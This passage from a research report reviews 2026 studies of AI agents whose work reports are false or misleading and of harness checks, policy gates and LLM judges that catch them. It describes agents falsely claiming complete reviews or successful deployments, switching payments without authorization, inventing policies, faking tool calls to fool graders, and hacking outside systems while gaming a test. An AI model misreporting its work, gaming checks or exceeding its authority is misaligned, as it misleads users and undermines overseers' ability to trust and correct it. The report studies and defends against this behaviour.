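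Even by this lenient standard, the twelve models left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time, did not mention the gap 27.5% of the time, and admitted it only 19.6% of the time. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report, either a false claim or an omission, ranged from 59.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so the problem persists in 2026 models.

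The team planted one to four defects in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete. In a separate experiment with six models, the team required agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents. This made complete coverage more common, but agents failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model.

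These rates apply to long and demanding reviews. The team enlarged the file sets because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. It also designed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is responsible. Developers reward a model for outputs that a grader rates highly, and a grader that sees only the final report cannot distinguish finished work from a convincing description of it. Claiming to have finished a tedious task also takes far fewer steps than finishing it. The experiment did not test this explanation, but OpenAI has given a similar one for false claims by its earlier model o3, which it traced to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI reported that it reduced the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure.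 The three GPT-5.6 models in the experiment came later, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

### False reports in real programming work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, looked for the same behavior outside benchmarks. They drew a random sample from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and compared 435 of the agents' work reports with the actions recorded before them. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. This category is broader than false success because it also includes, for example, reports in which the agent presents a guess about the cause of a bug as fact, even if the guess might be right.

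The team also analyzed 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Several of these claims came with genuine, favorable technical signals.

In one session, an agent pushed a fix for a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but its result named an older version, which was still running. The new build had not started. A canary release can similarly be approved before it is running if the approval rule does not check which version is being measured.

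In another session, the agent had to resolve conflicts in a pull request, a proposed change to shared code. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a branch in the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the work did not reach the pull request. The push succeeded, and nothing in its result revealed the mistake. The developer noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts.

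A third agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all serious security findings. The page still requested 100 results, so the new default had no effect. A fourth agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it.

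Agents also invented rules about how tools behave. One claimed that a message was missing because the tool never prints it in a trial run, until the user supplied trial-run output that contained it. All these cases come from disputes that users started, so they may not resemble the false reports that users accepted.

### Correct results reached by breaking the rules

A run can end in the right state even though the agent broke a required procedure to get there. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this corrupt success. They had three models attempt the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, four times each. GPT-5 then graded every trace on six points: whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it said it had done, reported data correctly, respected the customer's wishes, and answered the customer's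 questions. A successful run that failed on any of these points counted as corrupt.

| Model and domain | Success rate | Success rate without violations | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
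| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Counting violations can change which model ranks higher. Mistral has a higher success rate than Kimi on retail tasks, but a lower one when only runs without violations count as successes. GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% in all four without a violation.

One of Kimi's airline runs shows why outcome checks pass such cases. A customer wanted to move an Atlanta-to-Philadelphia trip to the following day, in the cheapest economy seats.

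1. The agent found a suitable connection and told the customer that the second flight left at 5:00 PM. The tool had returned 23:00, six hours later.
2. The customer accepted and asked for the refund to go to a travel certificate.
3. The booking system rejected the certificate with an error. The agent switched to the customer's gift card without asking and repeated the call, which succeeded.
4. The benchmark compared the database with the expected state. The flights, date, cabin and payment method all matched, so the run received full marks.

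The wrong departure time appeared only in the conversation, so comparing databases could not detect it. The comparison also missed the unauthorized switch because the expected solution used the gift card too. The trace shows two calls that the agent had to repeat, a profile lookup with a mistyped user ID and the rejected payment, but such isolated errors would not normally trigger an error-rate alert.

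An invented policy may not cause any errors. In another run, Kimi told a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that does not exist in the airline's policy. Mistral charged a customer $209 after the customer had agreed to $69. When a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member, GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed a regular membership, and then transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member. The run passed because the agent had consulted the profile and left the database unchanged. A colleague who trusted the summary could have granted her compensation she was not entitled to.

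The range of 27% to 78% counts minor lapses, such as an unanswered question, the same as serious ones, such as an unauthorized charge. Cao and colleagues read all 131 successful airline runs that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed 93.8% to 95.2% of the flags, depending on the model. They report no similar check of the runs GPT-5 passed, so the number of violations it missed is unknown. This matters most for GPT-5's own result, because it graded its own runs and came out best.

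The benchmark's expected states can also be wrong. In one task the agent correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket and offered a new booking instead. The customer agreed, but the simulation ended before the agent could make the booking, and the run passed. If the agent had made the booking, the run would have failed, because the task allowed no change to the database. If τ²-bench contains similar tasks, some of Advani's false successes may be legitimate work that the agent reported truthfully.

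*MANTRA* (2026) describes a method for generating tasks that test whether agents follow written procedures. Six models each attempted 285 of these tasks five times, and none reached very high compliance. Some models changed records too early. Qwen3.6 never did so on the airline and retail tasks, which may explain why it did best on them.

Agents have also taken unauthorized actions outside simulated systems. Smyth and colleagues recount a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents supposed to run in isolation hacked into Hugging Face's systems while trying to game a test. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected a grader to inspect the transcripts and were trying out ways to tamper with them. A check that relies on the trace therefore needs a record the agent cannot alter.

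### Code that passes its tests and is still insecure

Programs are usually checked with tests, which can miss a security hole just as a database comparison can miss a misstated departure time. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini. The agents had to write a secure version of unsafe code or repair a known vulnerability, and their runs produced 1,030 valid traces. The team first checked whether the code parsed and passed the available functional tests, then applied a security scanner and a risk score to the patches that passed. This flagged 252 patches as suspicious, and manual review confirmed that 170 of them were insecure.

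In one task, a program built an operating-system command from outside input, which allows an attacker to add commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables, but kept the unsafe call. The tests used only harmless input, so the patch passed.

In 82 of the 170 cases the agent left out a necessary protection, as it did here. In 52 it created a new vulnerability, for example by writing a password into the program. In the remaining 36 it added a protection that was incomplete or that an attacker could bypass. The researchers rated 22 of the 170 cases as critical. Dividing 170 by 1,030 would not give a meaningful failure rate, because they chose many of the later tasks to find more examples of particular failures.

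Four of the frameworks split the work among several agents with roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer. In one task, the program had to read a file that the user named and return its contents. The planner listed the steps for reading the file and formatting the response, but omitted the requirement to keep requests inside a safe folder. The engineer implemented the plan as written, so an attacker could request files from elsewhere on the machine. The reviewer checked whether the program performed the requested functions and approved it. Each agent treated the previous agent's output as its specification, so neither the engineer nor the reviewer added the missing requirement.

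These four frameworks accounted for 115 of the 170 cases. In 31 of them the weakness began in the plan, and in another 29 it began as a gap in the software's design. In 27 the design stage introduced a new vulnerability, as when a framework generated configuration files beyond the requested patch. All three patterns included a reviewer that did not stop the flaw. This does not show how often reviewers fail, because the collection contains only flaws that survived to the final patch.

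All the results come from one small, older model, so a stronger model might leave fewer vulnerabilities. The frameworks tended to fail on the same tasks. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks produced a patch with the same type of vulnerability, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 cases. Bai and colleagues cannot tell how much of this overlap comes from the shared model and how much from the shared tasks and similar prompts. If the model is the cause, a reviewer that runs on the same model as the engineer is likely to overlook the same flaws.

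## Checking an agent's results against system state and fixed rules

A program can catch the shop agent's false refund claim by searching the refund table for the order number and finding no entry. It doesn't need to evaluate the text of the reply. This is an exact check, a test that every correct result must pass. A result that fails must therefore be wrong, but a wrong result can also pass.

A benchmark can compare the final database with a correct one, but the operator of a live agent can't, because nobody has worked out in advance how each customer's case should end. The operator can instead write conditions that every genuine refund meets: a record exists for the order, its status is "processed", and its amount does not exceed what the customer paid. The check also depends on whether the agent claimed a refund. Instead of searching the closing message for phrases, the operator can require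 the agent to fill in a field such as "refund issued: yes or no" and compare that field with the refund records.

### Reading a record back after writing it

A tool's response doesn't always match what the tool did. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes four ways this happens. A connection can time out after the server has already acted. A query can reach a copy of the database that does not yet contain the change. An action with several parts can complete only some of them and still return a success code. Another process can change the record after the agent last read it.

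Their remedy is to wrap each tool in code that tests a postcondition, a statement that must be true of the records after the call. The test only reads data, so it is safe to repeat. It can return unknown as well as true or false, because a missing record may not be visible yet.

The postcondition has to cover the whole intended effect. In one of the two test tasks, the agent records an invoice. A check that the row exists would pass even if the amount were missing, so the wrapper also compares the invoice number and amount with what the agent sent. Someone has to write these conditions for every tool, because they cannot be derived from the API call alone.

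The wrapper mainly prevents duplicates. After a timeout, it reads the record before retrying, and it attaches a key that lets the server recognize a repeated request. Mansoor and colleagues ran 300 simulated sessions with a small Google model. They report that the wrapper led to significantly fewer duplicate actions than simply retrying, with a similar rate of task success. But their published algorithm tests the postcondition only if the response is ambiguous. It ends the call after a success response, so it would miss a partly written invoice that returned a success code. To catch silent failures, the operator also has to read the record back after apparent successes.

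A record can also change between a check and the write that depends on it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) compares three guards against this. The first blocks the write if anything in the system has changed, the second if the record the agent read has a new version, and the third only if the condition for the write no longer holds. Suppose a colleague corrects the phone number on an order while the agent prepares a refund. The first two guards would block the refund, but the third would allow it because the shop has not yet refunded the order.

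### Conditions before and after a call

A precondition must be true before a tool call, and a postcondition must be true after it. For a tool that lists files, *ToolGate* (2026) requires that the current folder exist before the call and that the returned list match the folder's contents in ToolGate's own model of the file system. The postcondition is useful only if that model is accurate.

Many agent programs contain some of these checks, but few contain enough. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model. A language model derived the necessary conditions for each call from a description of its purpose, without seeing the code, and the researchers compared these with the conditions in the code. The program checked something both before and after the call in 82% of the places, but the code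 failed to meet 63% of the expected conditions, and only 5.3% of the places met all of theirs.

The coding agent Codewhale, for example, runs a model's reply as a Python program whenever the reply contains a block with a certain label. It does not check whether anyone has approved running the code.

Weng and colleagues also distinguish conditions the program tests from those it only requests in the prompt. Of the conditions on the prompt side, 67% were only requests, which a model may not follow. They then examined 60 mechanisms by which a missing condition could lead to an attack. They triggered 38 of them in running systems, and enforcing the condition in code stopped all 38. Three people reviewed the automated analysis, but the 63% depends on which conditions a model classified as necessary.

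### The count identity

Conditions on records do not help when the agent only reads data and the service returns a wrong total. For filtered counts, Dip and colleagues use an identity that any correct service satisfies:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose a catalog holds 120 liver samples, 45 human and 75 non-human. An agent asks for human liver samples, and the service reports 45 records. The harness then sends two more queries, one for non-human liver samples and one for all liver samples. The service reports 75 and 120 records, so the three counts are consistent (45 + 75 = 120).

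If the server ignores the species filter, all three queries return 120. The identity then reads 120 + 120 = 120, which is false, so the harness knows that the service did not answer the request. It needs no knowledge of the correct number. Other faults change the three counts differently (the numbers are invented):

| Server's behavior | Liver and human | Liver and not human | All liver | Identity |
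|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 | 75 | 120 | Holds |
| Ignores the species filter | 120 | 120 | 120 | Fails |
| Adds one to every count | 46 | 76 | 121 | Fails |
| Ignores the word NOT | 45 | 45 | 120 | Fails, although 45 is correct |
| Also matches "humanized mouse" (10 samples) | 55 | 65 | 120 | Holds, although 55 is wrong |

With two or three filters, the harness repeats the test for each one, which takes up to six extra queries. An earlier version tested only the last filter and missed faults in the others.

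The identity assumes that every record either meets a condition or does not. If 10 of the 75 other samples had no recorded species, many databases would leave them out of "not human", and the counts would add up to 110 (45 + 65) instead of 120 even though the service worked correctly. The identity can also fail when totals are estimates or change between queries. It held on all 25 live queries the team tried, but that is a small number.

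If the service returns a list, the harness can check that each record meets the filter, that no record appears twice and that the length matches the reported total. It can also change a filter's value and see whether the count changes. In the team's probe of public APIs, changing the value caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names.

The simplest test compares each request with the service's published list of parameters and rejects any name that is not on it. On nine real APIs with one wrong filter name in the documentation, this check alone reduced wrong answers by the open-weight models from 89.8% to 21.0%. Correct answers rose from 3.5% to 70.8%, because the rejection prompted the agent to rewrite its query. The team's full system did no better than this check, with 21.3% of answers wrong.

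Checking parameter names against a list does not catch wrong values. When the documentation for iNaturalist gave the wrong date format, 97.1% of answers were wrong without the parameter check and 100% were wrong with it. The full system, which includes the value swap, reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct. In the remaining 77.1%, the agent gave no count.

### SilentGuard: re-check, then release, withhold or warn

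Dip and colleagues built these tests into SilentGuard, an addition to the harness that handles every tool result as follows:

1. It runs the available checks and releases the result unchanged if all of them pass.
2. If a check fails, it sends the same call once more and releases the new result if that one passes.
3. If an exact check fails again, it removes the value and tells the agent that it could not verify it.
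4. If only a learned check fails again, it leaves the value visible and adds a warning. A learned check is a rule that a program has inferred from earlier correct results, so it can be wrong.

When a check fails, SilentGuard withholds the result if the check's estimated false-alarm rate is 1% or less, and warns if it is higher. For a learned rule that held on n correct examples, the estimate is 1/(n + 2), so the rule would need at least 98 examples to justify withholding. No learned rule had more than 52, so SilentGuard withheld results only when exact checks failed.

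For count questions, the harness also controls the final answer. The agent may report only a count that passed the check, and that count must come from a query with at least as many conditions as any other query in the run. Without this requirement, an agent could verify the number of liver samples and report it as the number of human liver samples. The harness rejects an unverified count twice and then answers that the count cannot be determined.

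### Evidence, permission and enforcement

The team tested which parts of this design matter, using the catalog of 400 invented records and the six server faults. Seven open-weight models ran every setup. "Evidence" means the results of the extra queries, and the judge is a separate language model that rates each tool result as trustworthy or suspect:

| Setup | Uses the evidence | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
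|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | No | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Permission to abstain | No | 73.3% | 86.1% |
| Judge advises the agent | No | 71.7% | 80.7% |
| Judge can block the result | No | 70.8% | 83.7% |
| Judge advises the agent | Yes | 71.2% | 86.5% |
| Judge can block the result | Yes | 6.1% | 81.7% |
| Warning from the check | Yes | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | Yes | 18.2% | 83.5% |
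| SilentGuard withholds the value | Yes | 1.7% | 84.9% |

A judge that can block an agent's answers does little good without evidence to check them against. When the judge saw only the request and the response, it could not recognize a false count, and 70.8% of answers stayed wrong even though the harness enforced its decisions. When the same judge was given the evidence, 6.1% stayed wrong.

Evidence also helps little if the agent can ignore it. The judge with evidence flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of those without one. When its verdict was only advice, the agent still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the flagged runs. The agents did notice the problem. In a test with an earlier version of the warning, their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

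This is likely because agents treat a number as the expected answer. Telling them they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced the rate of wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. But that rate ranged from 0% to 59% across models, so an operator could not rely on the instruction after switching models. With SilentGuard, no open-weight model exceeded 4%.

Hiding a failed count from the agent matters as well as rejecting it. In another setup, the harness accepted only verified counts but left failed ones visible. On average, 8.8% of answers were wrong, and one model got 24.8% wrong. Agents often sent different queries until one passed the check, then reported its count even though that query answered a different question.

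The three GPT-5.6 models also needed enforcement. SilentGuard left between 0.0% and 1.4% of their answers wrong and kept 98.1% correct on fault-free tasks. A warning alone was partly effective for GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3% wrong), but Terra and Luna still gave wrong counts in 53.9% and 63.2% of runs. When the models had to run the identity check themselves, only 4.5% of answers were wrong, but correct answers on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models refused almost everything.

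### What withholding costs

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. Of the runs with a fault, 95.8% ended without a count, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the lost correct answers probably came from the server that ignored NOT, where the reported count was usually right but the check failed.

The overall effect depends on how often faults occur. If a fault occurred in a quarter of the tasks, an unguarded agent would answer 90% of all tasks, and 24.6% of its answers would be wrong. With SilentGuard, it would answer 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of its answers would be wrong. An operator whose users can consult another source may prefer fewer, more reliable answers.

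The 1.7% applies to faults that the identity could expose. After freezing the design, the team wrote six new fault types and ran them through the harness without a model. Wrong counts fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct ones from 38.9% to 19.0%. All 53 remaining wrong counts came from faults that kept the identity true. In one of these, the server matched word stems instead of whole words, much as "human" matches "humanized" in the table of invented counts.

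An alternative is automatic repair, in which the harness recounts the records by another route and releases the new count if it passes a check. On the original six faults, this produced 57.3% correct answers and 3.0% wrong ones. On the 216 tasks with new faults, it released 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones. Of the wrong counts, 49 were repairs that the harness had marked as verified, which would give a user more reason to trust them than ordinary wrong counts.

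SilentGuard needs no additional model calls, but its queries and the agent's extra turns take time. An average run with a fault lasted 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2 and used 9,055 tokens instead of 3,183. The judge with evidence took 47.2 seconds and used 6,287 tokens.

Sending every call twice is a poor substitute for SilentGuard. It completed more ToolMaze tasks when a fault disappeared after the first call (60.4% compared with 47.6%). But it does almost nothing against a server that ignores a filter every time, and it repeated bookings, payments or messages 2.36 times per run.

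### Checks learned from clean runs

No equation relates a share price or a delivery date to the result of another query. For such results, *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) infers rules from runs without faults. The program keeps a rule only if it held in every example. For example, a price must be positive, an order status must be one of the known values, a start date must not be later than the end date, and the payment must equal the sum of the items. The program derived 15,041 rules from 400 ToolMaze workflows in under two seconds, without calling a model.

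When a result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves the result in place and adds a note that names the broken rule and lists other tools the agent could use. The agent may ignore the note. In an audit on ToolMaze's harder tasks, the detector flagged 79.6% of the corrupted results and 1.39% of the clean ones. If one tool result in 100 were corrupted, about 37% of the detector's flags would be correct.

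Across four models, the notes raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. A fifth model, from another company, completed 20 of 80 tasks with the notes, up from 5. The list of alternative tools appears to account for the gain. Removing the list but keeping the warning returned completion to the unguarded level, and restoring the list added 11.4 percentage points. On retail tasks from τ-bench, the notes helped when an order had an impossible status, raising completion from 6 to 20 of 50 tasks. They did not help when the payment did not match the items, a fault despite which most runs succeeded (35 of 50 with or without the notes).

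These results seem to conflict with those of Dip and colleagues, who found that 72.2% of answers were wrong with Outcome Monitors and 74.0% without them. The results differ because the faults were different. A wrong count is still a positive whole number in the usual field, so it breaks no learned rule. The rules fired on 3.5% of the runs with a wrong count and 6.2% of those without one, so blocking when a rule fired helped no more than warning.

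Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the limits of their detector with eight fault types based on Wu's incident classes. Someone who did not know the detector's rules wrote the faults, and the detector caught about 46% of them. In one of the two models tested, it caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 in believable text. The corrupted values spread into later steps in about a fifth of the runs where the team could trace them. Roughly two thirds of those runs still counted as completed, so a completion score would have missed the corruption.

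False alarms can also do harm, even though the agent can ignore them. On 114 pairs of fault-free runs, the notes coincided with five additional successes and five additional failures, so all the net gains come from runs with planted faults. At the unfavorable ends of the confidence intervals, the notes would help on balance only if at least 32% of tasks contained a fault, probably far more than in most live services. The case for using learned checks in production therefore depends on keeping false alarms rare and harmless.

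### Gates that block forbidden actions

A check on results comes too late for an action that the shop cannot undo, so a policy gate tests the action before it happens. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) added four gates to the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. With GPT-4o-mini, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without any tool error.

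Suppose a customer asks to cancel a ticket and gives a false purchase time to qualify. The agent accepts this time and calls the cancellation tool. The gate intercepts the call, reads from the database the fare, the timing, the insurance and the flights already taken, and rejects the cancellation with a reason, and the agent can then plan again. On one such deceptive task, agents with gates succeeded in all 16 attempts, while those without gates succeeded at most once in 16.

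Over all 50 tasks, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with different random seeds and three times as many runs gave 30.8% and 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the team did not repeat that test, and the confidence interval for the gain reaches almost to zero. The team wrote the gates and evaluated them on the same tasks, so the gains might be smaller on new ones.

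Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked action with the benchmark's reference solution and found that the gates differed greatly in how often they were right to block. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times, and a gate on changes to the number of passengers was right all 9 times. A gate that required the agent to read a record before changing it was right in 70 of 90 cases. The baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42, so it mostly prevented legitimate changes. The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate.

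A gate that blocks an action does not complete the task. In one case, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts. Gates also add little if the tools already enforce the policy. On eight retail tasks with such tools, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% when gates were added, largely because a bug in a gate blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

Writing every gate by hand takes work. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a compiler that uses a language model to help turn one-page policies into gates. Each rule covers a list of tools, so it can miss harmful actions that use other tools. In one test case, a harmful goal involved a tool that wasn't on a rule's list, but a broader rule about what the user had requested caught it.

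### Testing the checks themselves

A check may never fire because nothing is wrong or because the check is broken. In Wu's personal-assistant system, 67 checks ran empty code for months. The program that ran the checks looked for their code in one field of a configuration file, but the code for these 67 was in a field with a different name. Empty code runs without error, so each check counted as passed.

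A procedure Wu calls sabotage validation revealed the fault. For each new check, someone creates the violation it is meant to catch, confirms that the alarm goes off, and then removes the violation. One new check stayed green during this test, and investigating it led to the other 67. The same procedure exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text.

An operator could test the refund check by deleting a refund from a test database and seeing whether the alarm fires. A proper test would also include legitimate changes, which a check can wrongly flag or block. The baggage gate blocked two forbidden changes, so testing it only with a deliberate violation might have suggested that it worked. Testing it with a set of legitimate changes would have revealed that it blocked some of those too.

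Operators also have to decide what happens when a check crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the agent's action proceed and record the error, so that a faulty check does not stop legitimate work. In Wu's system, this choice hid a failure. An automated edit added a line to eight scripts without the import it needed, so the new validation step crashed in all eight. A guard caught the error and skipped the step, and every test still passed. Operators who let actions proceed after a check crashes need a separate alarm for the crash.

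A related mistake is to treat a failed lookup as a clean result. Some of Wu's diagnostic tools returned nothing because the operating system denied them access, and the system recorded the empty results as normal. This check also needs the "unknown" verdict that Mansoor and colleagues use.

Working checks mostly guard against known problems. Wu reviewed his first 15 incidents and asked whether the checks in place beforehand could have caught each one. They could have fully prevented none of them and given a partial warning in two. In 12 cases, no check covered the kind of problem that occurred. The checks he added afterwards would at least partly block a recurrence in 13 of the 15 cases. Wu made these judgments himself about his own system, and he reviewed only incidents that the checks had missed, so the results do not measure how many problems the checks stopped in total.

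The 87% also depends on turning a lesson into a check that runs automatically. Two days after Wu fixed a missing import in one script, the automated edit repeated the mistake in eight others. He found that no problem recurred once he had built a scanner to search all the code for it.

### Tasks without an exact check

Dip and colleagues classified 84 operations from the documentation of 13 public APIs. All of them allow the parameter check, and 61 also allow an exact check of the result. These 61 include all 43 search and list operations but only 5 of the 16 that fetch a single record by its identifier. For example, if a service returns an outdated address for a customer, a second query to the same service may not reveal the error. The 13 APIs are well documented, so the share of operations that allow an exact check is probably lower elsewhere.

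Even where an identity exists, it tests only whether the service's answers agree with one another. The team built a server that inflates every filtered count and adjusts the complementary counts to match. The full check caught at most 2.8% of its false answers. Only an independent source, such as another database, could expose the rest.

A check also cannot test a filter that the agent never sends, as in the searches for "used" cars instead of certified pre-owned ones. To catch the omission, a program would have to compare the agent's request with the user's intention, which exists only as free text.

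Automated checks can also enforce only some policy rules. A gate can check whether a ticket is refundable because the fare and date are in the database, but it cannot determine whether a customer's reason counts as an emergency. Reddy and colleagues exclude rules that require legal interpretation or human judgment. Database records also don't show whether a research report is complete, a summary is fair or a reply is considerate.

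Some statements can be only partly checked by a program. When the airline agent gave 5:00 PM as the departure time of a flight that left at 23:00, the correct time was in the tool's result. A program could extract every time from the agent's message and search for it in that result, but it would also have to work out which flight each time refers to. Otherwise, it could accept the wrong time if another flight left at 5:00 PM.

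## Grading live conversations with language models and human reviewers

Teams use human reviewers or an LLM judge to grade things that have no exact check, such as whether the agent answered the customer's question. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output or trace. It can grade thousands of conversations a day, but its grades are of little use until someone has measured how often they are wrong.

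### From a trace to a failure rate

An online grading pipeline for the shop's support agent could work like this:

1. The harness records the full trace, including every tool result and the policy text the agent received. The chat alone would not show that the agent never called the payment tool.
2. A program picks the sessions to grade. A random 5% of 20,000 daily sessions gives 1,000. The shop may also grade every large refund, but it has to keep those sessions out of the random sample, or they would distort the estimated failure rate.
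3. When a session ends, the judge receives the trace and a rubric, which is a list of questions with rules for answering them.
4. The pipeline stores each answer with the judge's reasons and the versions of the agent, the judge and the rubric.
5. Sessions that leave the judge unsure go to human reviewers, together with a random selection of the rest.
6. The shop compares the judge's verdicts with the reviewers' labels, estimates the judge's recall and false-alarm rate, and uses them to correct the failure rate.

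*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Meta, where agents answer customers on behalf of many businesses. Each judge answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent followed the business's procedure, and separate code combines the answers into a result for the whole conversation. All judges read the business's facts from one shared store, because a promise of three-day delivery can be true for one merchant and false for another. Changing the judges or the combining rule can change the reported failure rate even if the conversations stay the same, so the pipeline must store their versions.

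A rubric item for the refund task could read:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | If the agent told the customer that it had issued a refund, does the trace show a successful payment call for the same order and amount? |
| Pass | The trace contains the call and a result that confirms it |
| Fail | The agent claimed a refund, but the call is missing, failed, or used another order or amount |
| Not applicable | The agent did not claim to have issued a refund |
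| Unknown | The trace is incomplete, or the payment result is ambiguous |
| Evidence | Cite the call and its result. The agent's own statement does not count |

The evidence rule resembles a judge prompt in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents stay within what their users authorized. Under that prompt, the judge must prefer concrete evidence to the agent's claims and answer "no" if the evidence may be insufficient. In live monitoring, a separate "unknown" answer is more useful because a person can then resolve the case. If the shop can query its refund table, an exact check is more reliable than this rubric item. Rubrics are more valuable for matters no table records, such as whether the agent gave the right reason for a refusal.

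### How judges did on false success

Advani tested whether judges could tell false successes from genuine ones in 295 τ²-bench traces, which also included honest failures. Five models read the traces under five prompt conditions. Three of them also received the benchmark's own task specification, which lists the expected actions and which the agent never had. The table gives the AUROC for false success against genuine success:

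| What the judge received | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.576 | 0.573 | 0.478 | 0.488 | 0.530 |
| Trace without the closing message | 0.640 | 0.551 | 0.554 | 0.521 | 0.534 |
| Trace without any agent text | 0.605 | 0.545 | 0.550 | 0.545 | 0.479 |
| Full trace and a checklist | 0.576 | 0.517 | 0.522 | 0.494 | 0.538 |
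| Full trace, to be read turn by turn | 0.590 | 0.535 | 0.513 | 0.458 | 0.500 |
| Full trace and the task specification | 0.632 | not tested | not tested | 0.529 | 0.528 |

No combination exceeded 0.65, and guessing would score 0.5.

Advani's explanation is that judges reward confident closing language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated traces with words such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to "completed" than traces that admitted failure, whatever the real outcome. In a small experiment that supports this, GPT-4o took traces that had honestly reported failure and rewrote their closing messages to claim success, without changing the tool calls. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 such traces.

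But wording can't be the whole explanation. Removing the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.576 to 0.640 but lowered DeepSeek-R1's, and every judge still scored close to chance. The judges also often failed to detect missing or incorrect necessary actions, even when they had the list of expected actions.

In the paper's AppWorld test, the same judges reached an AUROC of at most 0.54. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test contained only failed runs. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and the score measured how well their answers separated false successes from honest failures. The right answer was "no" in both groups, so a perfect judge would also have scored about 0.5.

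Advani also reports that the best judge found 13% of the false successes when it flagged 10% of the traces, while a simple word-based classifier found 72%. The reported precision implies that about 45% of the judge's test set were false successes, compared with about 7% of the classifier's. At 45%, even a perfect judge could find only 22% of the false successes by flagging 10% of the traces. AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, and the classifier still led on it, 0.83 to 0.64.

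The prompts may have limited the judges' performance. They allowed only a one-line verdict, so models that don't reason before answering could not work through a long trace first. But the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did no better. Stronger models than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 now exist, so 0.65 is not a limit for judges in general. The result is still a good reason to test a judge on known false successes before relying on it.

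### Judges that can query the system

The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a conventional judge as one that grades only the material it is given. A judge with tools can also run the agent's code, open its files or query the database. For the missing refund, it could search the refund table.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with and without tools on 155 tasks and 516 traces from web search, file and database work, and office software. Tools raised F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, by an average of 0.13, to 0.72. To limit costs, the team gave tools only to DeepSeek-V3.2 and to GPT-5 mini at a low reasoning setting, so stronger models might gain more. Dip and colleagues similarly found that a judge that could block answers became effective only once it had evidence from extra queries.

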